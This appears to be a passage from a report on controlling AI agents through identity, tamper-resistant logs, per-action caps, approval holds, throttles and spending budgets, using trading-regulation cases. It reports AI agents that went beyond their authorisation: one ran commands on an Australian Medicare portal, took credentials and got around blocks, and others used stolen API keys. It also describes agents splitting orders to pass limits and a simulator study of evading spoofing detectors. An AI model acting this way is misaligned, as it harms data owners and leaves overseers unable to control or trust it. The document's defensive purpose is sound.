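Suppose P8 misreads the broker's confirmation and sends the order again every minute. If the agents share a key, the broker can apply only the limit it has set for Northgate as a whole. Northgate then has to cancel the key to stop P8, which also cuts off T3 and any agent that sells bonds to raise money for wages. If each agent has its own identity, the broker can refuse the second order, because it would bring the total to $76,000, above the $40,000 in grant 2. Northgate can also withdraw grant 2 and leave the other agents running.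 If P8 also works for Northgate's pension fund under a separate grant, a system like VERA would let that work continue, though Northgate would probably want to suspend P8 entirely until it had found the fault.

Separate grants also help show who made a mistake. If P8 bought the wrong bond, Ortiz can compare order 5512 with grant 2. If they match, T3 chose the wrong bond; otherwise, P8 did. With a shared key, she would have to work this out from the agents' messages, which may not have been kept.

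Attenuation limits each grant separately. T3 can't give P8 more than $100,000, but it could give three agents $40,000 each, for a total of $120,000, so someone also has to charge all three grants to a single running total for Northgate.

A gateway can hold P8's signing key, as it does other keys, and sign on the agent's behalf. The gateway should also write the log, because an agent that can edit its own log can hide its mistakes. A common way to make a log tamper-resistant is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone changes the entry for order 5512, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Northgate could still rewrite every entry from that point on, so it should regularly send the latest hash to the broker or another outsider. These measures protect entries after the gateway has written them, but they can't reveal an action that bypassed the gateway.

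### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia tested how attribution works when an agent carries no identifier that the other side can read. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia website that publishes totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which carries much of OpenAI's statement, the agent was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It used an experimental model that OpenAI ran only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. The agent ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records.

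Attribution should have been easy because OpenAI developed the model, ran the agent and set the task, so there was no customer or other company to trace. But Services Australia heard nothing for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the access. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

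For at least four weeks, therefore, OpenAI knew which agent was responsible while the agency that needed to fix its server did not. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he now thinks it is better to notify people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also look at why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

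The website's design may be part of the explanation. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes archived code that sent visitors to a guest entrance, which signed everyone in automatically without a password. A log of guest visits could record the time and network address of each visit, but not who was responsible. Researchers Martin interviewed or cites doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese had said the agent found a way around blocks that were refusing its requests.

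A guest entrance would explain how the agent got in without a password, but not why it was running commands on the server. OpenAI's own account also makes the innocent explanation less likely, because the company accepts in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to. However, that account has changed. The September email said that a review had found no evidence of access to credentials, while the later statement lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. When Martin's article appeared on 25 September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders could not check either version. This is why a log needs to be tamper-resistant and why somebody other than the operator should hold a copy or at least its hashes.

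The Medicare discovery depended on another incident. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, but Scientific American reports that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. According to Fortune (2026), an alert about unusual identity-related requests followed on 19 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI began the review of older activity that uncovered the Medicare case only after this finding. It probably traced the Hugging Face attack in days, rather than the weeks the Medicare case took, because it knew from Hugging Face's disclosure what to look for.

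Searching old records without such a lead is expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using about 7,000 specialised processors. It had notified more than 100 organisations by early October. A log of outgoing requests, sorted by the website that received them, would probably have been much cheaper to search. RTS 6 requires a trading firm to be able to identify the party responsible for every order, so the firm can't wait for a complaint before arranging how to do so.

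The Australian government responded in November with plans for an AI regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting cybersecurity incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes a possible criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Such an offence would make it more important to identify the model's developer as well as the operator and the principal.

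### Privacy, stolen credentials and false identities

Identifying every agent could also make it easier to track people. If someone's shopping agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a political website, the three could combine their records. The usual solution is to give each service a different code that only the operator can link to a name. The service can still block the agent or complain to the operator, and a court can order the operator to reveal the name. But separate codes make it harder to notice one person misusing many services, which is the pattern European regulators wanted a unique client identifier to reveal. They also rely on the operator to keep good records and answer promptly. For a small purchase, privacy seems worth these drawbacks, while a large trade may justify a permanent identifier that a regulator can read.

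Stolen credentials cause a different problem, because the logs alone would point to the credentials' owner instead of the agent that used them. The agents in the 2026 incidents repeatedly used stolen credentials. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents searching the web for exposed API keys and using them to take data from an FBI crime-statistics site. Someone had left one of the keys on a page of the code-sharing site GitHub. In Australia, agents also used an exposed key to query the Victorian health department's reporting system, according to IT-Online.

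Better credentials can reduce this risk. An ordinary API key works for anyone who has a copy, whereas a system like AP2 also requires proof that the sender holds a separate private key. Short expiry times and narrow permissions limit the damage if both the credential and the private key are stolen. These measures don't stop an attacker who hijacks the agent itself, for example with a hidden instruction in an email, because the agent then signs the attacker's request with its own credentials. The record would correctly identify the agent, so the operator could stop it, but would not show that the agent's principal had wanted something else.

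The third objection is that a dishonest operator can lie. Signatures make it hard to impersonate a known agent, but they don't stop someone from creating a hundred new ones. If each new agent gets a $500 allowance, the operator has $50,000 to spend. So the allowance has to belong to a principal whose identity somebody has verified, as a bank or broker does when it opens an account. India adds a check on the software by requiring the exchange to approve an algorithm and issue its identifier.

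An operator may also send agents with no identifier. A bank can refuse them, because it already refuses anonymous customers, but a public statistics website exists partly for visitors who don't want to log in. Even there, researchers can sometimes work out who is responsible. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records from a website-scanning service to link probes of several sites in May and June to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI. According to Martin, OpenAI accepted that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was reviewing. But the findings came months after the probes, too late to help stop the agents. A public site can limit its losses in the meantime by letting anonymous visitors read published tables and requiring an identified account to run a program on its server.

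## Setting price, value and volume limits on a single action

Once a gate can identify the agent behind an action, it can apply that agent's limits. The simplest limits restrict the price, quantity and total value of each individual action. They are good at catching mistyped numbers, misread invoices and confused units, because these mistakes often make an order ten or a thousand times too large.

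European trading rules require limits on the price, value and volume of orders. Article 15 of RTS 6, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, requires investment firms to block or cancel orders outside a price collar and to keep orders of uncommonly large value or volume out of the order book, the exchange's list of waiting orders. The article also caps the number of messages. The price, value and volume checks are separate, and FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet* gives each its own code in electronic trading messages.

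### What each check needs

A volume cap needs only the quantity and the unit it is measured in. A value cap also needs a price, because it limits price times quantity. A price collar needs the order's price, a reference price to compare it with, and a width. The width should vary by product, since a 10 per cent move is enormous for a short-term government bond and ordinary for a small company's shares. Article 15 requires collars to differentiate between instruments and to apply both to each order and over a period of time.

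Suppose a purchasing agent buys keyboards for a company. The reference price is $40 with a 10 per cent collar, and no order may exceed 500 units or $15,000. The agent submits an order for 450 keyboards at $43 each.

| Check | The order | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | $43 | $36 to $44 | Pass |
| Maximum volume | 450 units | 500 units | Pass |
| Maximum value | 450 × $43 = $19,350 | $15,000 | Fail |

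The price and quantity are each a little high, but neither is alarming alone. Only the value cap catches the combination, by limiting the agent to 348 keyboards at $43 each.

The volume cap is worth keeping in case the price data are wrong, because the other two checks both depend on a price. If a faulty feed reports keyboards at $4, the collar moves to between $3.60 and $4.40, and the value cap allows 3,750 units. The volume cap still limits the order to 500. When the price data are correct, the volume cap has no effect with these settings, because 500 units at $36, the lowest price the collar allows, cost $18,000, which is already over the $15,000 value cap.

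Some orders don't specify a price. A market order instructs the broker to trade at the best price available, so the gate has no price to check against a collar at submission and must estimate the order's value to apply a cap. A purchasing agent that clicks "buy now" without recording the amount creates the same problem. The gate can require a maximum price on every order or hold orders that lack one.

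### Choosing the reference price

How well a collar works depends on its reference price. Common choices in trading are the latest trade, the best price currently offered and the previous day's close. Digital AI Finance's *Risk Controls & Pre-Trade Checks*, an unofficial guide to the systems of the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, gives the latest trade as the reference, or a theoretical price if there has been no recent trade. It describes one band with a fixed width, typically 20 to 30 per cent either side, and another that adjusts to recent price swings.

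A reference price that follows the market keeps the collar from blocking normal orders after a real price change, but it can also follow a mistaken price. If the keyboard agent's reference resets to the last price the agent paid, a supplier can raise the price by 10 per cent with each purchase without ever breaching the collar. The price goes from $40 to $44, then $48.40, and passes $85 at the eighth purchase. A second, fixed band prevents this. For example, the gate could also refuse any price more than 25 per cent above the one in the annual supply contract. According to the same guide, Deutsche Börse added a fixed outer band to its volatility checks in July 2024 because the moving band could widen too far in a sudden crash.

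For a purchasing agent, the contract price or the median of several past purchases is usually a sensible reference. The price on the seller's page is a poor reference because the seller, or anyone who can alter the page, could move the collar. The gate also needs a rule for when the reference is missing or out of date, and holding the order is safer than substituting a default price.

To choose the width, the owner can run the past year's orders through the proposed limits and count how many they would have blocked. If the company paid between $37 and $42 for keyboards all year, a 10 per cent collar would have blocked none. The owner should then test some deliberate errors, such as a price with an extra zero, to confirm that the limits stop them. A February supervisory briefing from the EU's markets regulator (ESMA, 2026) covers these controls. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* interprets it to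 mean that ESMA expects firms to support their settings with quantitative evidence, as well as to have the controls.

### Rejecting, holding or warning

A hard limit blocks the action, while a soft limit only gives a warning that can be dismissed. A gate can also hold the action until a person approves it. The table shows all three responses for the $19,350 order.

| Response | What happens to the order | If the order was right | If the order was wrong |
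|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | The gate refuses it and gives the reason | The company waits for its keyboards | Nothing is bought, though the agent may try again |
| Hold | It waits for a named person to decide | The purchase is late, and the price may change | The error is caught if that person looks closely |
| Warn | It goes ahead unless someone cancels | Almost no delay | The error goes through if someone dismisses the warning |

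Rejection is the only response that doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but an agent can get around it by splitting the order. If it learns why the gate refused the order, it can resubmit 348 keyboards for $14,964 and then another 102 for $4,386. Both orders pass, and the company still spends $19,350. The agent need not be trying to cheat, because splitting an order is an obvious way to finish its task.

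People also split orders that exceed a limit. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup's London broker to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price, to move the client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff split the purchase in two and entered the first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit, in the closing auction. They missed the deadline for the second part and did not see that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The lone purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of banks and large brokers, describes the case. When two actions only make sense together, the gate should accept both or reject both.

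A warning is weakest when it goes to the agent itself, because the model receives it as more text and it can fail in the same ways as an instruction in the prompt. For soft limits to help with an AI agent, the warnings have to go to a person who can still stop the action. Holding the action does this by default, since it stays pending until that person decides.

Traders use both hard and soft limits. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. A soft limit can be set close to normal activity because a false alarm causes a delay of only a few seconds, but a hard limit must be set further out or it will keep stopping legitimate trades.

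### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Four years after the rejected orders, the same Citigroup firm made a far larger mistake with both kinds of limit in place. On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, which is a group of orders for different shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, the order screen let the trader enter the basket's size either in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

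The trader checked the total, but the field they looked at relied on an outside price feed that was unavailable, so the software used a price of minus one instead. It multiplied 58 million units by minus one and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counts 65 warnings about hard limits; the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down. One soft limit, of $100 million on the whole basket, was the right test for this error, but it also lacked market data, so it produced only a message that the total could not be found.

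| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system stop some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system does not accept others, because of closed markets and missing data | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls in the trading system suspend orders that have begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain free to trade until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

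By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. The losses could have been far worse, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. The algorithm sold about $100 million a minute, which gave the trader time to notice an unexpected position and find the error.

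The existing hard limits applied to each company's shares separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. With 349 orders in the basket, a $2 billion limit on each allowed a total of $698 billion. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so most passed. The system had no hard limit on the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, and the FCA found that such a limit would have stopped every order. A hard limit on each order as a share of the stock's average daily trading would also have stopped them all. Citigroup already applied one, at 95 per cent, to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

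Both regulators criticise the design of the pop-up, and few people would read its 711 lines, but a better list would probably not have been enough. After the trader dismissed the warnings, a final window showed the correct total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A person who has just checked the number and dismissed a page of routine warnings will probably confirm the next prompt too.

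Within two weeks Citigroup had added the $4 billion limit on baskets and cut the limit on each order to $250 million. The lower order limit alone would still have allowed $87 billion across 349 orders. The new basket limit is 69 times the $58 million trade the trader intended, so a tenfold error of $580 million would pass it. Only the $100 million soft limit would catch that error, which is a good reason to make soft warnings few and readable.

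The trading system also suspended orders in a stock if the stock's price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold for suspension from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. At 15 per cent, the control suspended only eight orders. A limit loosened for an emergency should have an expiry date, after which the gate automatically restores the old setting.

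Other firms' controls also had gaps. In 2024 ESMA and national regulators followed up on the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets by examining firms' pre-trade controls. Most firms had them, but the resulting briefing, reproduced in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), describes their practices as "often divergent and not always robust". It also suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change a threshold.

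### Sending larger actions to a person

Some blocked orders are legitimate, so someone must be able to release them. Article 15 allows a release only for a specific trade, on a temporary basis and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk management function has to verify it, and a designated person has to authorise it. If the company really needs 450 keyboards, the easiest way to let the order through would be to raise the cap to $20,000, but that would also raise it for every later order.

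*Provable Authority* applies a similar rule to an AI agent that pays invoices for a company called Acme. The agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice from an approved supplier without asking. When an invoice exceeds the agent's authority, the agent can only propose the payment. Jane, the manager who delegated that authority, then approves a hash of that exact transaction. Above $25,000, a second person must also approve. Jane's approval does not raise the agent's limits for later invoices.

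Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose making this the norm for agents that deal with customers, and call it "bounded action authority". Each agent *s* has a ceiling *κ*(*s*), and each action *a* has a size *v*(*a*), such as the dollar amount of a refund. The agent may act alone only if *v*(*a*) ≤ *κ*(*s*). The system sends anything larger to a human approver instead of refusing it or carrying it out automatically.

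The ceiling applies however confident the agent is. Aldridge and Krawciw also propose a stop that triggers when a model's internal confidence drops, but they point out that this would miss an agent that confidently misreads a customer's request. They want a lower ceiling for an agent that executes its own decisions than for one that only drafts them. People outside the team that develops the agent should set and review the ceiling, because a team judged on the quality of the agent's conversations has a reason to raise it. Since many small actions can add up to a large one, each agent also has a ceiling on its total over a rolling period. An agent that exceeds this total may not act alone again until someone has reviewed what happened.

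The paper proposes this mechanism but reports no test of it. To illustrate the underlying problem, it cites a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The ruling shows that firms can be bound by their agents, but the case does not fit a ceiling well, because a ceiling works on actions of known size and a chatbot's promise has no amount attached when the customer reads it. To cover promises, the firm would have to stop the chatbot from making any that its other systems had not approved.

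Human approvers also need a limit on what they can approve. At Citigroup, the human in the loop was the trader, who clicked "OK" on $196 billion. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which proposes rules for AI agents in regulated finance, distinguishes actions an agent may take alone, actions that need approval, and actions that are prohibited even with approval. For the keyboard agent, the company might allow orders up to $15,000, hold those up to $50,000 for approval, and refuse anything larger. Those purchases would have to go through the company's ordinary buying process, without the agent.

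### Testing order caps in a simulated market

It is hard to measure what a cap prevents or costs in a real market, because nobody can replay the same morning without the cap. *TradeGauntlet*, the simulator mentioned earlier, allows such replays. Its order book covers a single product, with other traders' buy and sell orders waiting at three prices on each side, 10 lots at each price. Nandi and colleagues ran the same price movements with different gates, so they could attribute differences in the results to the gate with more confidence.

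The per-order gate caps order size relative to the market. It refuses any order larger than twice the quantity others are offering at the best prices, so the limit is normally 20 lots. It also stops a trader from quoting at a third price on the same side or trading against their own waiting orders (a self-match). The aggregate gate adds a cap on the total quantity a trader has waiting on one side, also set at twice the quantity others are offering. If a trader splits a 60-lot order into six orders of 10 lots to get past the per-order gate, the aggregate gate normally refuses the third because it would bring the total to 30 lots.

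The study covered 1,680 sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. In half the design, the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply, and in the other half it acted as a market maker, quoting prices to both buyers and sellers. The sessions included sudden price jumps, reversals and periods when other traders withdrew. The study used detectors for self-matches and for three patterns of spoofing, which means placing orders one plans to cancel to mislead others about demand.

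Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task, and as market makers they triggered only self-match alerts. Haiku matched with itself much less often than Sonnet, in 3 of 240 sessions without a gate and never with one. The one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's alerts without clearly reducing its trading. With the same reminder, Haiku traded 2.8 fewer lots a session and had no detectable drop in alerts.

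Sonnet lost 15 per cent of its volume under the aggregate gate, or 3.2 lots a session, and the size cap accounted for little of that loss. The cap produced 9 of the 89 refusals, far fewer than the rule against a third price level. An owner who saw only the 15 per cent loss might loosen the size cap and gain almost nothing, so the gate should record which rule refused each order.

The researchers also measured how much a tighter cap hindered simple scripted traders with legitimate aims. At twice the quantity others were offering, the cap had almost no effect on two scripts that worked through a large order gradually. When they halved the cap, one of these scripts filled 20 percentage points less of its order, and the large market makers were shut out almost entirely. Lost volume can overstate the harm, since one patient market maker lost 31 per cent of its volume under the looser cap with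 no detectable change in profit.

### Why zero alerts do not prove good conduct

The detector found no self-matches because the gate had refused all 16 of Sonnet's attempts. This result shows that the gate works, but not that the model has learned to avoid self-matching. If the same model traded through a broker without that gate, the self-matches would probably return.

Nandi and colleagues prove the same point for order size. One detector raises an alert if a group of waiting orders reaches three times the quantity others are offering, and the aggregate gate admits an order only if the total waiting stays within twice that quantity. Let *d* be the quantity others offer when the last order in the group arrives, and *D* the largest such quantity for any order in the group. After the gate admits the last order, the total waiting is at most 2*d*, which is at most 2*D*. From then on the group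 can only shrink, as orders trade or the trader cancels them. The detector raises an alert only if the total reaches 3*D*, so it can never do so, however well or badly it recognises spoofing.

A scripted test showed this. The script placed six 10-lot orders, traded 2 lots on the other side and then cancelled the rest, and it repeated this through 40 sessions. The per-order gate allowed every order. The detectors for single large orders and for orders at several price levels flagged no sessions, while the detector that adds orders together flagged all 40. Under the aggregate gate, that detector flagged none because the pattern could no longer occur.

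There may also be no alerts because the detector is weak. The researchers asked Sonnet to design orders that would evade the rules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. An ordinary search program then tried 80 schedules of orders for each combination of gate and market behaviour. The researchers tested the 24 best on 100 new sessions each, and the spoofing rules raised no alerts in any of the 2,400 sessions. In a market that reacted strongly to waiting orders, one schedule without a gate kept 81 per cent of the script's benefit from moving the price. It placed two 40-lot orders, one after the other. When it traded, only one was still waiting, and that order was too far from the best price for the rules to count it. A detector trained on examples of such schedules caught all 2,400 sessions, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate large market maker.

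These results come from a simplified market with one product, one trader under test, and no delays, auctions or rival exchanges. Its price reactions were estimated from five US stocks on a single day in 2012. The evasion also partly depends on the simulator's calm prices. When some of the schedules were replayed on real price movements without a gate, the rules raised alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. The language-model results cover two models from one company, with one wording of each prompt, and 7 to 8 per cent of sessions were incomplete. The size of the effects may well differ elsewhere, but the argument about the gate and its detector doesn't depend on the simulator. Anyone who reviews an agent should therefore count the attempted actions that the gate refused, as well as the alerts.

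### Payments, refunds, deletions and messages

Outside markets there is often no price that updates every second, but many actions have a natural reference amount. An owner can compare a supplier's invoice with the purchase order, and a refund with what the customer paid. Deletions and messages have no price, so the owner has to limit something else.

| Action | Reference for a collar | Cap on one action | What can still go wrong |
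|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment | Amount on the purchase order | Dollars per payment | The right amount goes to a fraudster's account |
| Refund | Amount the customer paid | Dollars per refund | The agent gives credits or upgrades worth more |
| Deletion | None | Files per command, with a separate cap on permanent deletion | The one file deleted is the only copy |
| Message | None | Recipients per message, and how many are outside the company | One recipient gets a confidential file |

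The main difficulty with limiting payments and refunds is that money can leave in several forms. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a customer support agent that needs approval for refunds above a threshold but could give away the same value through a series of small credits or an account upgrade. The paper therefore applies the approval rule to any action that gives away value, whichever tool the agent uses. As the paper describes it, a person must approve even a $5 credit. If the owner exempts small amounts to save time, the agent can again split a large refund into small credits, so the approval check needs a running total for each customer.

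Aldridge and Krawciw suggest that each institution score actions without a dollar value on a severity scale and apply the same ceiling. This works for a single action. Archiving an email might score 1 and deleting it permanently 10, with a ceiling of 5 for an agent acting alone. It works less well for their rolling total, which would treat ten archived emails as equal to one permanent deletion. The scores only rank the actions, so adding them has no clear meaning.

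Separate limits avoid this problem. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each session six ceilings, including ceilings on the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data and the cumulative extent of possible damage. Software outside the agent keeps the count. An email agent like Yue's could then be allowed to archive 200 messages but not to permanently delete any. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* also lists reversibility, exposure outside the organisation and data sensitivity as separate parts of an agent's authority.

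A cap on the number of tool calls or messages doesn't limit how much each one affects. One tool call can run a script that deletes hundreds of emails, and one message can go to a mailing list with 10,000 members. The gate therefore has to work out how many files or people an action would reach before allowing it. If it can't, the safest response is to hold the action.

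## Setting limits on the rate of actions and messages

Limits on the size of each action don't stop a long run of ordinary-sized actions, like the millions of small trades at Knight. A throttle slows such a run by limiting how many actions can occur in a given period.

FIA's *MiFID II Minimum Standard Recommendations for ETD eTrading*, guidance from a futures industry trade association, gives two purposes for throttles: managing a trading venue's capacity and helping to prevent a "runaway algo". A venue can process only so many messages a second, and too many from one member can delay everyone else's orders. Slowing a runaway program also gives people time to notice the fault. RTS 6, the European Commission's rules for trading firms, requires monitoring systems to alert staff within five seconds of an event. At Knight's rate, about 7,500 executions would have gone through in that time, while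 a throttle of 20 orders a second would have let through 100 orders.

Protecting a service and protecting a user's data often call for different rate limits. A mail service may easily handle 50 deletions a second, but nobody can check deletions at that speed. The agent's owner therefore needs a much lower limit than the service's own to protect the inbox.

### Message limits in trading

The message cap in Article 15 of RTS 6 covers requests to submit, modify or cancel orders. The firm must count each order towards its limits immediately. If the count lagged, a fast program could send thousands of orders before the cap took effect.

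Under Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, trading venues must also limit the number of orders each member sends per second. They must have a policy on the interval over which they count orders, equal treatment of members, and what they do after a member hits the limit. Venues publish these arrangements but may keep the number private. FIA wants venues to publish their maximum limits because members like to set their own limits below the venue's and stop a fault closer to its source.

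FIA also asks venues to treat a member that reaches the limit once differently from one that reaches it often. The same distinction is useful for AI agents, because an agent that reaches its limit once is probably busy, while one that stays there for an hour is probably stuck. Operators can tell the two apart from the gateway's log of refusals.

EU venues also limit the order-to-trade ratio, which compares the orders a member sends with the trades that result. A member that sends 1,000 orders and makes 50 trades has a ratio of 20 to 1. A high ratio means the member uses a lot of the venue's capacity for little trading, and it can be a sign of spoofing. A limit on this ratio would not have stopped Knight's unwanted orders, because they resulted in trades. For an AI agent, the equivalent is the number of attempts per success. An agent that completes only two of 400 payment attempts has a problem,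 even if it never exceeds its throttle.

### The token bucket

A common way to build a throttle is the token bucket. A token here is permission for one action, and has nothing to do with the tokens of text that a language model processes. The gate works as follows:

1. The bucket starts full, with *b* tokens.
2. The gate adds *r* tokens a second and discards any that would take the total above *b*.
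3. When an action arrives and the bucket has a token, the gate removes one and lets the action through.
4. When the bucket is empty, the gate refuses the action or holds it until the next token arrives.

The bucket holds at most *b* tokens at the start of any period of *T* seconds and gains at most *rT* more during it. Since every action uses one token, at most *b* + *rT* actions can pass in that period. With *b* = 20 and *r* = 2 per second, the limit is 20 + 2 × 60 = 140 actions in any minute.

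Two simpler methods are fixed and sliding windows. A fixed window counts actions since the last reset, for example at the start of each minute. A sliding window counts actions in the previous 60 seconds. The table compares the methods with settings that all allow an average of 120 actions a minute.

| Method | Setting | Most actions in any 2 seconds | Most actions in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
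| Token bucket | 20 tokens, refilled at 2 a second | 24 | 140 |
| Fixed window | 120 per clock minute | 240 | 240 |
| Sliding window | 120 in the previous 60 seconds | 120 | 120 |

The fixed window performs badly because an agent can use one minute's allowance just before the reset and the next minute's just after it. Dust, which sells a platform for AI agents, uses a fixed window to limit spending. It blocks a standard customer's API calls after $1,000 in a day and resets the count at midnight UTC, so a runaway program could spend almost $2,000 around midnight. The sliding window enforces the per-minute total most strictly, but it lets all 120 actions through at once, and the gate has to store the time of each one. With a token bucket, the gate stores only the current number of tokens and the time of the last update.

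Anthropic's API documentation, *Rate limits*, describes a token bucket that may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. An agent's owner can choose the bucket's capacity, *b*, based on the largest burst the agent normally needs, and the refill rate, *r*, based on how many wrong actions would be tolerable before someone could stop it. For example, a bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains one every ten seconds would allow at most 50 deletions in five minutes.

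Holding an action is fine for an email that can go out a minute late, but it is usually better to refuse a stock order, because its price may be out of date when it leaves the queue. Held actions are still pending, so a kill function has to clear the queue as well.

### Disabling an agent that repeats itself

A token bucket keeps refilling, so a faulty agent can keep acting indefinitely at the permitted rate. RTS 6 therefore also requires a repeated-execution throttle, which counts how many times a trading strategy has been applied. After a set number of repetitions, the system shuts down automatically and stays off until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

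This suits AI agents because they often retry failed tasks. Suppose a payment tool times out after sending the money. The agent receives no confirmation and tries again once a minute. The bucket in the example allows two actions a second, so it would never block these payments, and the agent could make 480 of them in an eight-hour night. A gate that disables the agent after three attempts would limit it to three payments. A person could then check whether the first one had gone through.

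The gate has to detect repetition, though. SD Times' *The $1.6 Million Weekend* points out that a standard gateway checks each request in isolation, so it cannot detect that request 847 resembles request 846. The gate needs a history for each agent, and it should compare what the actions do, because a model may word the same request differently each time. Paying the same supplier the same amount again would count as repetition, as would sending 30 reminders to one customer, but sending one reminder to each of 30 customers would not. This test would miss repeated payments if the agent changed the amount slightly each time, so the gate should also count payments to each supplier.

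When a limit resets matters as much as how many actions it allows. *Agent Iteration Budgets*, part of the documentation for the LiteLLM gateway, describes session counters that expire after an hour by default. This is a convenient way to clear finished sessions, but a loop that outlasts its counter may get a new allowance without anyone having checked it.

### Capping steps, time, text and spending

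A slow loop can waste a lot of money without coming near a rate limit. The SD Times article describes a hypothetical agent that repeats a $1.58 review of one contract a thousand times over a weekend, or about once every four minutes, at a total cost of $1,580. The article reaches the $1.6 million in its title by assuming that the same thing happens to a thousand contracts. It names no company, so the figure is an illustration.

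Stopping such a loop requires caps on an agent's totals as well as its speed. AWS's *Observability and cost controls* describes caps on steps, time and text in Amazon's cloud software for running agents. LiteLLM also offers a cap on spending, but each of these caps has limitations.

| What the cap counts | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, each a round of reasoning and action | 75 per run, the AWS default | One step that starts a long script |
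| Running time | 3,600 seconds per run, the AWS default | Several sub-agents spending money at once |
| Tokens of text | No AWS default, so the owner must set one | Paid searches and other tools |
| Spending on the model | $5 per session, in LiteLLM's example | Purchases the agent makes with a company card |

A cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. In Anthropic's *Session budgets*, an owner can attach a budget to a saved set-up that starts many sessions, but the budget applies to each session separately, so a $20 budget allows up to $2,000 across 100 sessions. AWS recommends setting separate limits for each cycle, task and day, and enforcing them outside the agent's own loop. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, links an agent's level of autonomy to such budgets, the tools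 it may use and the gates it must pass.

Most spending caps allow a small overshoot, because the software checks the total between requests and lets the current one finish. Anthropic gives the example of a session with a 50-cent cap that stops at 53 cents. If several sub-agents are running, each can overshoot by the cost of one request, so the owner should set the cap a little below the most they can afford.

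The software also needs a price for everything the agent uses. In another agent system, documented in Docker's *Budget*, a model without a known price adds nothing to the spending total, so the cap may never take effect, however long the agent runs, though the user sees a warning. Anthropic's session budgets avoid this by preventing a session from starting with an unpriced model. A gateway from Anthropic instead charges unknown models at a default rate of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. It also estimates the cost of replies that the user cuts off, so an agent can't evade the cap by aborting its requests early. If the owner still wants to use a model with no price, caps on time and text are the sensible fallback.

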